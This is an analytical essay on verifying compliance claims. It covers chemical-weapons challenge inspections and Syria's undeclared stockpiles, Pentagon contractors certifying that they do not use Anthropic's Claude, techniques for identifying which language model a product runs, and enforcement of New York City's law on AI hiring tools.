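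With the minimum notice, trucks could leave the site for up to 24 hours before anyone had to record them, and the host could keep inspectors out of the buildings for five days. These delays matter less for chemicals than they might seem to, because five days is a short time to dismantle a production line and clean up after it, and inspectors can test for residue once they get in.

Inside the perimeter, the inspectors work under managed access. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers, or ask the inspectors to choose a set number of buildings at random instead of seeing all of them. It may also restrict the analysis of samples to whether they contain chemicals on the convention's lists or their breakdown products. This is a particularly good compromise, because the inspectors learn whether those chemicals are present but almost nothing about what else the plant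 makes. In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has covered or closed off is unrelated to the suspected breach. For example, it might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. The host may cite national security, but not to hide a breach.

The final report contains the team's factual findings and an assessment of how much access and cooperation it received. The assessment lets readers distinguish a clean result after a thorough search from one after three days among covered machines. The Council, not the inspection team, then considers whether the host has broken the convention and whether the accuser abused the right to request an inspection. If the accuser did, it may have to pay some of the cost.

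### Why no state has asked for one

Gade (2013), a former chief inspector at the OPCW, calls the challenge inspection the most significant aspect of the convention. Plenty of accusations could have led to one. For instance, Cuba accused the United States of breaking the convention at its Guantanamo Bay base, and the United States has made public accusations without requesting an inspection.

One explanation is that a request is politically risky. It is a formal accusation against another government, and the Council has to consider afterwards whether it was an abuse. The accuser must also reveal information behind its suspicion, which may come from spies or intercepted messages. The accused government can retaliate by requesting an inspection of the accuser's own military laboratories and chemical plants. The risk of retaliation should most deter countries with many such sites, which are often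 also the countries with the intelligence to make a good accusation.

The accuser also has to consider what happens if the inspectors find nothing. Suppose a government thinks it 70% likely that a site holds banned weapons, and that an inspection delayed by five days would have a 30% chance of detecting them. After a clean result, the government should still think it about 62% likely that the weapons are there. But the suspect can now cite an official report that inspectors found nothing, which will make the next accusation harder.

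The convention also offers milder steps. A state can ask another to explain itself, directly or through the Council, and the other must answer within 10 days. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the state can ask for further clarification, and the Council may have experts examine the available data. The state can then ask for a special session.

Governments have taken this milder route over Sudan, whose army the United States accuses of using chemical weapons. In July 2026 Sudan said it was ready to cooperate with the OPCW, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Sudan Opens Door to Int’l Probe into Chemical Weapons Allegations* (2026). The Washington Post later described videos, documents and messages about a secret chlorine stockpile, tests of chlorine bombs and a list of targets. In November the OPCW's director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, said some states had asked Sudan for explanations under Article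 IX and the OPCW had offered technical help, according to *禁止化学武器组织提议协助苏丹调查化武相关报道* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The next day, member states approved a new group of African members for the Executive Council that excludes Sudan from May 2027, according to allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan* (2026).

Milder steps can't be the whole explanation, because they depend on honest answers and a state may request a challenge inspection without trying them first. In Sudan's case, the fear of an inconclusive result seems at least as important. Chlorine has ordinary industrial uses, such as treating city water, so inspectors who found a store of it would still have to show what it was for.

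The right to request a challenge inspection may deter violations even if nobody uses it, because having to plan for inspectors at any site on short notice makes weapons harder to hide. The absence of requests does not show whether the right works, since perfect deterrence would also leave no violations to prompt them. But would-be violators can see that nobody requests inspections, and they may judge the risk to be low. Suppose that each year there is a 2% chance that someone requests an inspection of the site where a government has hidden weapons, and that the inspection would find them half the time. The risk of discovery is then 1% a year, or just under 10% over a decade, which a government that badly wants the weapons might accept. Syria's government accepted the risk of discovery even with inspectors in the country.

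### What Syria declared and what it left out

Syria joined the convention on 14 September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack on Ghouta, a district outside Damascus. It declared 26 locations linked to chemical weapons. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities Syria declared, and that all the declared chemicals removed from the country in 2014 have been destroyed. The process worked for the items Syria declared, as far as anyone could check them.

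Syria's first declaration had gaps, and from 2014 the OPCW's Declaration Assessment Team went through them with Syrian officials. By October 2021 Syria had accepted that the declaration was incomplete and had amended it 17 times because of the team's discoveries, according to al-bab's *Syria falls silent over claim Israel destroyed evidence* (2021). Each amendment filled a gap but also showed that the previous version had been wrong, which gave the team more reason to doubt the next one. The OPCW has reported 26 outstanding issues and resolved only seven.

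Stronger evidence came in April 2020, when the OPCW blamed the Syrian government for two sarin attacks at Ltamenah in 2017, three years after the declared stockpile was destroyed. al-bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021) concludes that Syria had either kept some sarin or started making it again. In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and the facilities behind the 2017 attacks, and to settle the outstanding issues. Syria did none of these, and in April 2021 the member states suspended several of its rights under the convention.

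Days after President Bashar al-Assad's government fell, the OPCW (2024) said that Syria might have left significant amounts of chemical weapons out of its declaration, and that nobody could still verify the fate of others it had declared. The second problem resembles that of Iraq's unaccounted-for bombs.

The new government let inspectors in, and they began visiting sites in March 2025. According to the OPCW's May 2026 report, more than 100 locations beyond the 26 declared ones may have been involved in the programme. By then inspectors had visited more than 20 locations, taken 19 samples and interviewed former weapons experts. Samples from decaying buried barrels contained a chemical warfare agent and one of its breakdown products, and later samples from the same barrels contained a second agent. In October 2025 the UK government's *Statement to the 110th session of the Executive Council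 of the OPCW* referred to evidence of a highly toxic nerve agent at a previously undeclared site.

The largest find came in May 2026, when a team found dozens of aerial bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents, at several undeclared locations in the northern coastal and central parts of the country. The rockets were of the type used at Ghouta in 2013, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026), and the bombs matched types from the 2017 attacks at Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* (2026). Syria then declared 42 of the bombs, and in August the OPCW verified their destruction. This was its first verified destruction of declared chemical weapons in Syria since 2014, according to Ibrahim's report for the Syrian state news agency,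 *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (2026). In early November, inspectors identified more suspected production or weapons equipment. Later that month, Syria announced the destruction of a first chemical missile, again under OPCW verification, according to Shatta's *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques* (2026).

The inspectors had therefore been right to withhold their approval. But they had not known where the weapons were, and visiting all 26 declared locations would not have revealed them. A challenge inspection might have found them, but only if a government had known which site to name. The discovery depended on a change of government in Syria. Syria's representative told the UN Security Council that by June 2026 the new authorities had arranged 32 visits and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents.

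Evidence can go missing even when the host cooperates. The Syrian army is investigating the disappearance of 75 undeclared cylinders from a location near Aleppo. The work is also far from finished. The OPCW reported that Syria's declaration "still cannot be considered as accurate and complete", with 19 issues open. Days later, in June, the UN's news service wrote prematurely that the May find "closes a long-standing gap" in Syria's accounting. France's delegate told the Security Council that the find was "only just beginning to reveal" the extent of the hidden programme. Inspectors went to high-priority sites first, so nobody can estimate what the remaining sites hold by scaling up from these results.

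### Three different verdicts

Syria's case helps to distinguish three conclusions that are easy to confuse: "we found no violation", "we cannot confirm completeness" and "the state is in breach".

An inspector's report of no violation is only as good as the search's probability of detecting one. Between 2014 and 2024, an inspector could truthfully have reported no violation at many of Syria's declared sites even though Syria had chemical weapons.

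When inspectors say they cannot confirm that a declaration is complete, they are judging the evidence the state has supplied. The assessment team reached this verdict because Syria's account had gaps and contradictions, and it did not need to find a bomb to do so. The verdict does not establish whether anything is hidden. UN inspectors reported similar gaps in Iraq, which turned out to have no stockpiles, while Syria turned out to have hidden munitions. Other evidence distinguished the two cases, above all the sarin attacks of 2017, which Syria could not have carried out if it had given up all its sarin.

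A finding of breach needs positive evidence that the state did something the treaty forbids. Under Article IX, the inspection team reports the facts and the Council decides whether they show a breach. The convention requires a complete declaration, so a proven omission is a breach, but an unexplained gap does not prove an omission. The May 2026 find confirmed some of the omissions that had long been suspected. Russia's delegate objected that the OPCW was too quick to assign blame. It is fair to ask for evidence of who made and stored each weapon, but the weapons match munitions from earlier attacks, which makes the former government by far the most likely owner.

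The three verdicts should also have different consequences. A failure to confirm completeness justifies more inspections or withholding a certificate. If the accusers treat it as proof of a breach, an honest state with poor records has no way to clear itself. But a dishonest state can leave gaps in its declaration unresolved for a decade, as Syria did, if they treat the failure as minor.

### Inspecting a software user

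If a customer could demand a challenge inspection of a contractor it suspected of using a banned AI model, the inspectors would want to secure the evidence on arrival. Filming the gates would achieve little, so they would need to copy the disks, the backups and the servers' working memory, which is lost when the machines lose power. They would also need the network connection logs, the list of accounts and access keys, and the bills from cloud suppliers. To preserve these records, they would have to suspend any automatic deletion of old logs and prevent all administrators, including those who work from home or for an outside firm, from erasing anything.

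The treaty's timetable would give the contractor far too long to destroy or move evidence. Chemical weapons are heavy, dangerous to move, and leave traces. The agent in the Syrian barrels was still detectable after the barrels had decayed in the ground. An administrator, however, can delete an account or a folder of logs in seconds. If the company encrypts its disks, destroying a 32-byte key can make everything on them unreadable. Copying a model elsewhere takes longer, but an employee can send the copy over a network or carry it out in a pocket, and the convention's rules would not allow inspectors to search the employee.

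Managed access would also need to change. Logging off the computers protects secrets at a chemical plant without hiding the chemicals, but at a software company it would hide most of the evidence. The rule on chemical samples adapts better. Inspectors could run an agreed search on the contractor's network logs that reports only whether and when any machine contacted the banned supplier. Both sides would have to examine the search program beforehand, and the inspectors would need some assurance that they had all the logs. This search would miss a model running on the contractor's own machines, so inspectors would also need a similar check of the files and running programs.

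Inspectors should start with records that the contractor doesn't control, because it can destroy its own so quickly. They could ask the supplier, the cloud provider and any outside backup company to preserve their copies before the contractor learns of the inspection. If the contractor's logs for the disputed week are missing and nobody else kept a copy, the inspectors should report that they cannot confirm the records are complete. Routine deletion could also explain the missing logs, so they would need more evidence, such as a supplier's bill for that week, before reporting a breach.

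## Defence contractors certifying that they do not use Claude

In the summer of 2026, Pentagon contractors began receiving requests to certify that they did not use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Each contractor searches its own systems, questions its suppliers and signs the certification without an inspector present, so the Pentagon learns only what the contractor was able and willing to find.

### The designation and the courts

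American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. The Pentagon replied that it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command" (O'Brien and Toropin, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*, 2026).

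On 27 February 2026 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon six months to do so. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, posted that no military contractor "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Hours later OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, both narrower than that post. The first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, lets the secretary exclude a supplier from purchases for national security systems, such as those that run weapons or carry intelligence. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), has contract clauses that restrict the use of a designated product to carry out a federal contract. In Anthropic's case, those clauses apply only to Pentagon contracts. The government has acknowledged in court that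 contractors may still use Claude commercially outside that work, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *DoW's Anthropic Ban Goes Live* (2026).

The Pentagon's chief information officer then gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Contracting officers had 30 days to notify contractors, who had to certify "full compliance" within the same 180 days, according to The Star's *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). A nearly identical memo of 2 April restarted the 180-day period, moving the deadline to 29 September, Breaking Defense (2026) reported.

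Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts, and the courts disagreed. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the § 3252 designation in March and ruled it unlawful on 27 August. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it, and that Anthropic could not access a deployed model to sabotage it. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) objected that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses. A senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist a week after the ruling, according to *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026).

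On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the FASCSA designation by two votes to one. The majority held that a supplier can be a risk because of "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a trade group that supported Anthropic in the case. *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a supplier which openly enforces limits on its product does not pose the sort of danger the law covers. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree.

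The split determines what a contractor's certificate has to cover. In preliminary hearings on § 3252, government lawyers said that the designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude under a general licence to write software for a national security system, according to Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* (2026). The FASCSA clauses restrict use "in contract performance", which arguably includes writing that software. A programmer's use of Claude could therefore be allowed under the § 3252 designation, yet the company may have to report it under the FASCSA clauses.

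### What a contractor must do

Under the FASCSA clauses, a contractor must watch for new exclusion orders, make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether it uses a designated product, report any covered use within three business days of identifying it, and plan how to limit the damage. Whether these duties apply to a given contract is less clear than the letters suggest. Wiley noted in April that the government had not issued a formal FASCSA exclusion order against Anthropic, and Mayer Brown wrote in July only that the designation "may trigger" these duties. Some contractors received requests under contracts that did not contain the relevant clauses.

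"Reasonable inquiry" is a modest standard. Clause 52.204-30 of the federal purchasing rules defines it as an inquiry designed to uncover information already in the company's possession, and it need not include an internal or outside audit. If an engineer uses Claude on a personal phone to draft a test plan for a Pentagon contract and tells nobody, the company will have no record of it. The company could then make a reasonable inquiry, find nothing and sign a false certificate in good faith.

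The penalties mostly target deliberate lying. Many of the questionnaires cite the False Statements Act, which makes it a crime to deceive the government knowingly and wilfully. The civil False Claims Act also covers people who seek federal money in reckless disregard of the truth. Both laws should discourage a manager from signing "no" while knowing that the company pays Anthropic. They do much less about an engineer who uses Claude on a phone without the company's knowledge. The three-day reporting rule may even make a nervous company reluctant to ask engineers about this, because their answers could give it something to report.

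### Three certificates that make different claims

There is no standard certificate. Mayer Brown describes agencies, and even offices within one agency, sending different wording with different deadlines. Prime contractors, which deal with the Pentagon directly, then write their own versions for their subcontractors. Three types were in circulation in July:

| Form | What the signer asserts | What could still be true |
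|---|---|---|
| Checkbox | The company does not use Anthropic products in performing a covered contract | Its marketing staff use Claude every day |
| Questionnaire | The answers are accurate on the company's own use, its deliverables, its suppliers' use and its future plans | A supplier gave a wrong answer, which the company passed on |
| "Verified absence" | A comprehensive audit of internal systems and lower-tier vendors found no Anthropic products | The audit missed something |

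A contractor that ticks the checkbox makes the narrowest claim, but it must first know which work belongs to which contract. Mayer Brown has also seen a checkbox worded so badly that a contractor could arguably tick either option.

The questionnaire also covers whether Anthropic's technology powers anything the contractor delivers, and whether any supplier further down the chain uses Claude in its part of the job. Most of this information is second-hand. The signer can use the suppliers' replies to support the statement "our suppliers report no use", but not "our suppliers do not use Claude", because the signer has never seen the suppliers' systems.

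"Verified absence" sounds the strongest, but it requires the audit that the purchasing rules leave out, and it is the claim most likely to be false. Suppose that 2% of suppliers who answer "no" are mistaken, independently of one another. With 40 suppliers, the chance that at least one has given a wrong answer is about 55%. With 200, it is about 98%. A large prime contractor could do everything right and still have almost no chance of being correct about its whole supply chain. The form's only alternative is to admit use and commit to full removal by a fixed date, so a contractor cannot give the most truthful answer, that it looked in specific places and found nothing.

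Mayer Brown's advice comes close to that answer. The firm tells contractors to name the contract, the clause and the systems they reviewed, to state their assumptions, and to avoid "certifying more than the company has actually verified". This advice is meant to protect the client, but it also gives the Pentagon a better certificate, because the Pentagon can see what the contractor did not check.

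### Searching one's own company

A hypothetical contractor with 2,000 employees that makes radar parts and wants to answer the questionnaire properly would probably start with its software inventory, the list of programs that its IT department has installed or approved. The inventory should show any copies of Anthropic's desktop program and coding tool. But employees can use Claude in a web browser without installing anything, and the IT department can rarely tell from a program's name which model it uses.

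An invoice from Anthropic is good evidence of a paid account, and its dates help if the company has to show when it stopped using Claude. But free accounts produce no invoice, and an employee may pay for a subscription personally. Customers can also buy access to Claude through large cloud providers, so the charge may be part of a long monthly computing bill, and the accounts department would need the itemized version to find it.

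Network logs can reveal use of the free accounts. Encryption hides what an employee typed but usually not which service the computer contacted, so the company can search its logs for connections to Anthropic's servers. It can also block those connections to enforce a ban. According to the California ruling, the Department of Homeland Security ordered "firewall blocks" to keep its staff from reaching Anthropic's tools. Neither logs nor firewalls cover a phone on a mobile network. Under the checkbox form, only work such as designing radar parts counts, and a connection record doesn't show whether the employee was doing that or planning a holiday.

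The contractor has to ask its suppliers whether purchased software uses Claude, because the software may reach Anthropic through the supplier's server, in which case the contractor's own log shows only the supplier's address. National Law Review's *The Government’s Attempted Anthropic Ban* (2026) points out that many commercial products offer Claude as one of several models. Supplier questionnaires are slow, and even a truthful "no" goes out of date if the supplier later switches models, so the questionnaire should also ask for notice of any change.

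Interviewing staff is the only one of these checks that can detect use of Claude on the engineer's phone, but it depends on people admitting to something their employer has just banned. Surveys suggest that unapproved or hidden use of AI is common. In a survey that Microsoft published in October 2025, 71% of British employees said they had used consumer AI tools at work without their employer's approval, and 51% said they did so every week. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie and colleagues, 2025) surveyed about 48,000 people in 47 countries and found that 57% of employees said they hid their use of AI and presented its output as their own work.

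These figures don't translate directly into a rate for defence contractors. Microsoft's survey makes approved AI tools look necessary, and Microsoft sells such tools. "Unapproved" covers any consumer product, whereas the certificates cover only one company's products. The 57% counts both hiding the use of a tool and presenting its output as one's own work, and someone may hide a tool that the employer allows. Defence firms also tend to control their computers more tightly than most employers. Still, if only 1% of the radar company's staff had used Claude on contract work without telling anyone, that would be 20 people. An anonymous survey that promised no punishment would probably find more of them than interviews with a manager, although it would not show which contracts they had been working on.

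### Claude inside other products

The Pentagon's move away from Claude shows how hard it is to tell when an organization has stopped using a model. One of the Pentagon's main uses of Claude was in Maven, the software company Palantir's system for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported the plan for the move. In early October, the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, in a story Prensa Libre carried as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). A week later, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said of Anthropic's AI, "It's already been replaced" (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

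Sankar is well placed to know which model Maven calls, but he also has a commercial reason to say that the change went smoothly. His statement does not specify what "replaced" covers. According to ARY News' *Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply chain risk*, Reuters reported in the spring that Maven used many prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's Claude code. If Palantir now sends those prompts to another company's model, Maven no longer runs Claude, but it may still contain work that Claude helped produce.

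A verifier can find out whether a system currently calls Claude, because the call needs a network address, an access key and an account. It is harder to find out whether Claude wrote part of the code, because the finished code need not carry any mark of it. The Star's report includes a warning that contractors may find it difficult to ensure their software is free of open-source code from Anthropic. A certificate covering only live connections would be much easier to check than one covering any use of Claude, past or present, which would be nearly impossible to verify. The narrower certificate would still address the worry that a supplier could interfere with a working system.

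### Supplier records and local copies

Claude runs on servers belonging to Anthropic or a cloud provider, and customers reach it over a network. This gives a verifier a second set of records, which the contractor can't edit. With the contractor's consent, Anthropic or the cloud provider could confirm whether the contractor had an account, when it last used the account and how much it paid. This would be better evidence than a search of the contractor's own files, particularly for when use stopped.

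It would miss employees' private accounts, which carry private email addresses, and products with Claude built in, where the account belongs to the product's maker. Anthropic sees even less of the government's own deployments. The California court found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot view the Pentagon's prompts, so records of use there would have to come from the Pentagon or from the contractor that runs the platform.

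The supplier of an open-weight model may have no record of its use. The website that distributed the file might have logged a download, but not what happened afterwards, and a contractor can run the model on its own server without a network connection. The verifier has to look for the file itself or for computers powerful enough to run it. A retrained copy will no longer match the original file.

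Contractors may soon have to make this harder kind of promise. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two committees of the House of Representatives published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, covered it in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. The chairs cite Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples, and attribute the models' appeal to low prices, good performance and easy customization. They recommend barring the models from federal contract work, and warn that removing them later would take years.

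If Congress followed that advice, a contractor would have to show that it does not use models that can run without producing a bill or connecting to China. A contractor that used a coding tool built on such a model might see only the American vendor's name. These models are attractive partly because they can be customized, but customization also makes them harder to recognize. A company that replaced Claude with a cheap Chinese model to comply with the ban on Claude could then find it harder to prove that it complied with the ban on Chinese models.

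### Guessing the model from its answers

When a supplier will not say which model its product uses, a verifier can look for evidence in the product's answers, because language models differ in how they phrase and format answers and how they refuse requests. The verifier collects answers from many known models and trains a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) to tell them apart. The verifier then puts similar questions to the product and uses the classifier to see which known model its answers most resemble. Asking the product which model it uses doesn't work well, because its maker can instruct it to give another name.

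Published methods for identifying a language model from its output are accurate under test conditions. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2025) identified 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy, using as few as eight questions. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun et al., 2025) describes a classifier trained to tell whether a text came from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini or DeepSeek. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and kept much of its accuracy when another model rewrote or translated the text.

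Suppose a test catches 95% of the products that run on Claude and wrongly flags 5% of the others. These rates are illustrative, since 95% accuracy among known models does not imply a 5% false-alarm rate for Claude. If 50 of 1,000 products run on Claude, the test flags about 95 products, and half of those flags are wrong. A flag alone does not justify cancelling a contract. Passing results are more useful, because only two or three of the roughly 905 products that pass would run on Claude. The test is therefore a reasonable way to choose which suppliers to question further.

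These tests would probably work less well on real products than they did in the experiments. A supplier may send easy questions to one model and hard ones to another, so that a test of eight questions never reaches Claude. It may restrict the product to filling in forms, which leaves little style to measure. A company can also train its own model on Claude's answers, and the test may then misidentify that model as Claude. The models in the published tests are now out of date, so a tester has to keep collecting new samples.

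Sometimes the verifier can instead ask the supplier which model it does use, since that claim is easier to test than a claim that it does not use Claude. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared a service's answers with those of the genuine model running on the tester's own machine. With about ten samples per question, the test typically detected a substituted or altered model 77% of the time. Of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's released version, though some of those providers may only have compressed the model to save money. The method needs a reference copy of the model, so it is much easier to confirm that a product runs Llama than that it runs another company's closed model.

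### The Huawei precedent

American contractors already sign similar certificates. Section 889 of the defence authorization act for 2019 bars federal agencies from buying certain telecommunications and video equipment from Huawei, ZTE and three other Chinese companies. Since August 2020 it has also barred agencies from contracting with companies that use such equipment. Contractors must make a reasonable inquiry, which need not include an audit. They have one business day to report any such equipment they find later.

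In one respect this older promise is easier to check than the new one, because it covers the whole company, whether or not the equipment is used for federal work. An inspector who finds a banned Huawei router doing an essential job in a contractor's sales office has probably found a violation, whereas a Claude subscription in the same office may be legal. A router is also a physical object with a serial number. But its brand may not identify its manufacturer, since other companies have sold cameras made by Dahua, one of the five, under their own brands.

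The best evidence on enforcement is a 2023 audit, *Multiple Award Schedule Contracts Offered Prohibited Items*, by the inspector general of the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency. It found that sellers' certifications had not kept banned equipment out of the agency's catalogue, and that the agency had not acted firmly enough against repeat offenders. Those goods were on open sale, and anyone could look them up. Equipment or software inside a contractor's offices is much harder for an outsider to see, so false certifications about it should be at least as easy to get away with.

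The Pentagon could estimate how many certificates of non-use of Claude are false by auditing a random sample of the contractors that made them. If it audited 60 and found no false certificates, it could conclude by the rule of three, with 95% confidence, that no more than about 5% were false. If the audits would have caught only half of the false certificates, the limit would be about 10%, or 1,000 in every 10,000.

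## New York employers and agencies that report no AI tool

A Pentagon contractor that receives a questionnaire about Claude has to give some answer, but New York City's law on hiring software requires disclosure only from employers that use such software. Someone who finds no disclosure on an employer's website therefore can't tell whether the employer had anything to disclose.

### Which tools the law covers

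The City Council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it in July 2023. The law covers software that uses machine learning or similar statistical methods to help decide who gets a job or a promotion, for example by scoring CVs. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law does not cover a tool that searches a database for people to invite to apply, because those people are not yet candidates.

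An employer or employment agency may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer or agency must post a summary of the audit on the jobs section of its website. It must also notify candidates who live in the city, through the website, the job posting, mail or email, at least ten business days before using the tool.

The audit compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group. In a worked example in DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), a tool selects 48% of men and 47% of women, so the impact ratio for women is about 0.98. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, but one below 0.8 is a common warning sign in federal discrimination cases.

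All these duties depend on whether the tool "substantially assist[s]" or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rule, it does so if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached some other way. A CV score that counts for 30% of a decision is therefore covered if seven other factors count for 10% each, but not if an interview and a written test count for 35% each. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2023) read the definition as apparently letting employers skip the audit if their use falls outside these circumstances.

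The employer judges for itself whether it must report its use of the software, and it can easily make an honest mistake. A manager may consider the score one factor among several but read only the applications the software ranked highest, so the software alone has rejected everyone else.

### What 155 students found

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained 155 Cornell University students to look for audits and notices as a job seeker would. The researchers randomly sampled 391 employers from a list made up largely of firms that had hired Cornell graduates. In October and November 2023, the students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its pages on two job sites. The researchers then removed other documents, such as diversity reports, that students had recorded by mistake.

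The researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice. Only 11 employers in the whole sample had posted both in a form that complied with the law as the researchers interpreted it.

This is an early result, from the law's first few months, and the sample leans towards professional jobs. The students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants. When the researchers followed up by email, 26 employers replied, and two supplied audit reports the students had missed. Another 23 said the law did not apply to them, which could mean that they used no tool or that they used one they considered outside the law's definition. One employer said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs.

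Wright and colleagues coined the term null compliance for the uncertainty that a missing disclosure leaves. They list seven possible explanations for a missing audit or notice. Only some of them involve breaking the law:

| What the employer may be doing | Does the law allow it? |
|---|---|
| Using no such tool | Yes |
| Using one without having heard of the law | No |
| Using one after deciding that the law does not cover it | Only if the decision is right |
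| Still looking for an auditor | Not if it uses the tool in the meantime |
| Keeping a completed audit off its website | No, if it uses the tool |
| Sending its notice by email or post | Yes, but the audit summary must still be online |
| Posting the documents where few people will find them | No, if they are not "clear and conspicuous" |

There is some evidence of deliberate concealment. Of 386 impact ratios in the published audits, only nine were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that figure. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had posted an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups and taken it down before the students began. It may have stopped using the tool, but the city's rule requires the summary to stay online for six months after the last use. Employers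 have good reason to hide a bad result, because a rejected applicant could use it in a discrimination suit.

These accounts make it likely that the published audits are more favorable than the unpublished ones, but they do not show how many employers without a published audit use a covered tool. The 5% publication rate depends on two unknown figures: the share of employers that use such a tool, and the share of those users whose audit a searcher can find. If 5% used one and all of their audits could be found, none of the other employers would be users. If 50% used one and about one in ten of their audits could be found, 47% of the other employers would be users. The students' results fit both cases, and searching the same websites for longer would not show which is more accurate.

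### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

The New York State Comptroller audited how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforced the AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. In December 2025, the Comptroller called that enforcement ineffective. DCWP had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

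The two reviews differed mainly in thoroughness. DCWP had not used its own formal Enforcement Workbook or consulted the city's Office of Technology and Innovation. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the Comptroller's staff raised problems with the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the public posting. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) takes the gap between the results as a sign that DCWP's criteria did not cover all the law's requirements.

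The 17 are possible breaches, and some companies may account for more than one. A document can look deficient and still be lawful. For example, an audit that reports no ratio for Native American applicants complies with the city's rule if they make up less than 2% of the data and the summary explains the omission. DCWP declined to investigate all 17 fully, so the number of real violations is unknown.

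All 32 companies had already published an audit. DCWP took their names from lists compiled at Cornell and by the ACLU, which could not have included an employer that had posted nothing. Both reviews therefore tested whether disclosures were correct, but not whether any were missing.

The city relied on complaints to find employers that had not disclosed their AI tools, and the complaint system worked badly. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's helpline, and 75% of them never reached the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP). An operator told one caller to complain to the employer. DCWP also asks people to name the tool, which a rejected applicant can seldom do if the employer has not disclosed it.

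Mayuga (2025) told the City Council in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* that the department had not received a significant number of complaints. DCWP later replied to the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But a system this unlikely to detect violations would have produced few complaints whether or not violations were widespread.

DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, to consult the technology office, and to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. It declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding unreported violations, citing limited resources. Mayuga had already testified that the department lacked AI expertise and had received no new resources to acquire it. These constraints are real,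 but the refusal leaves employers that report no AI tool almost as unlikely to be checked as before.

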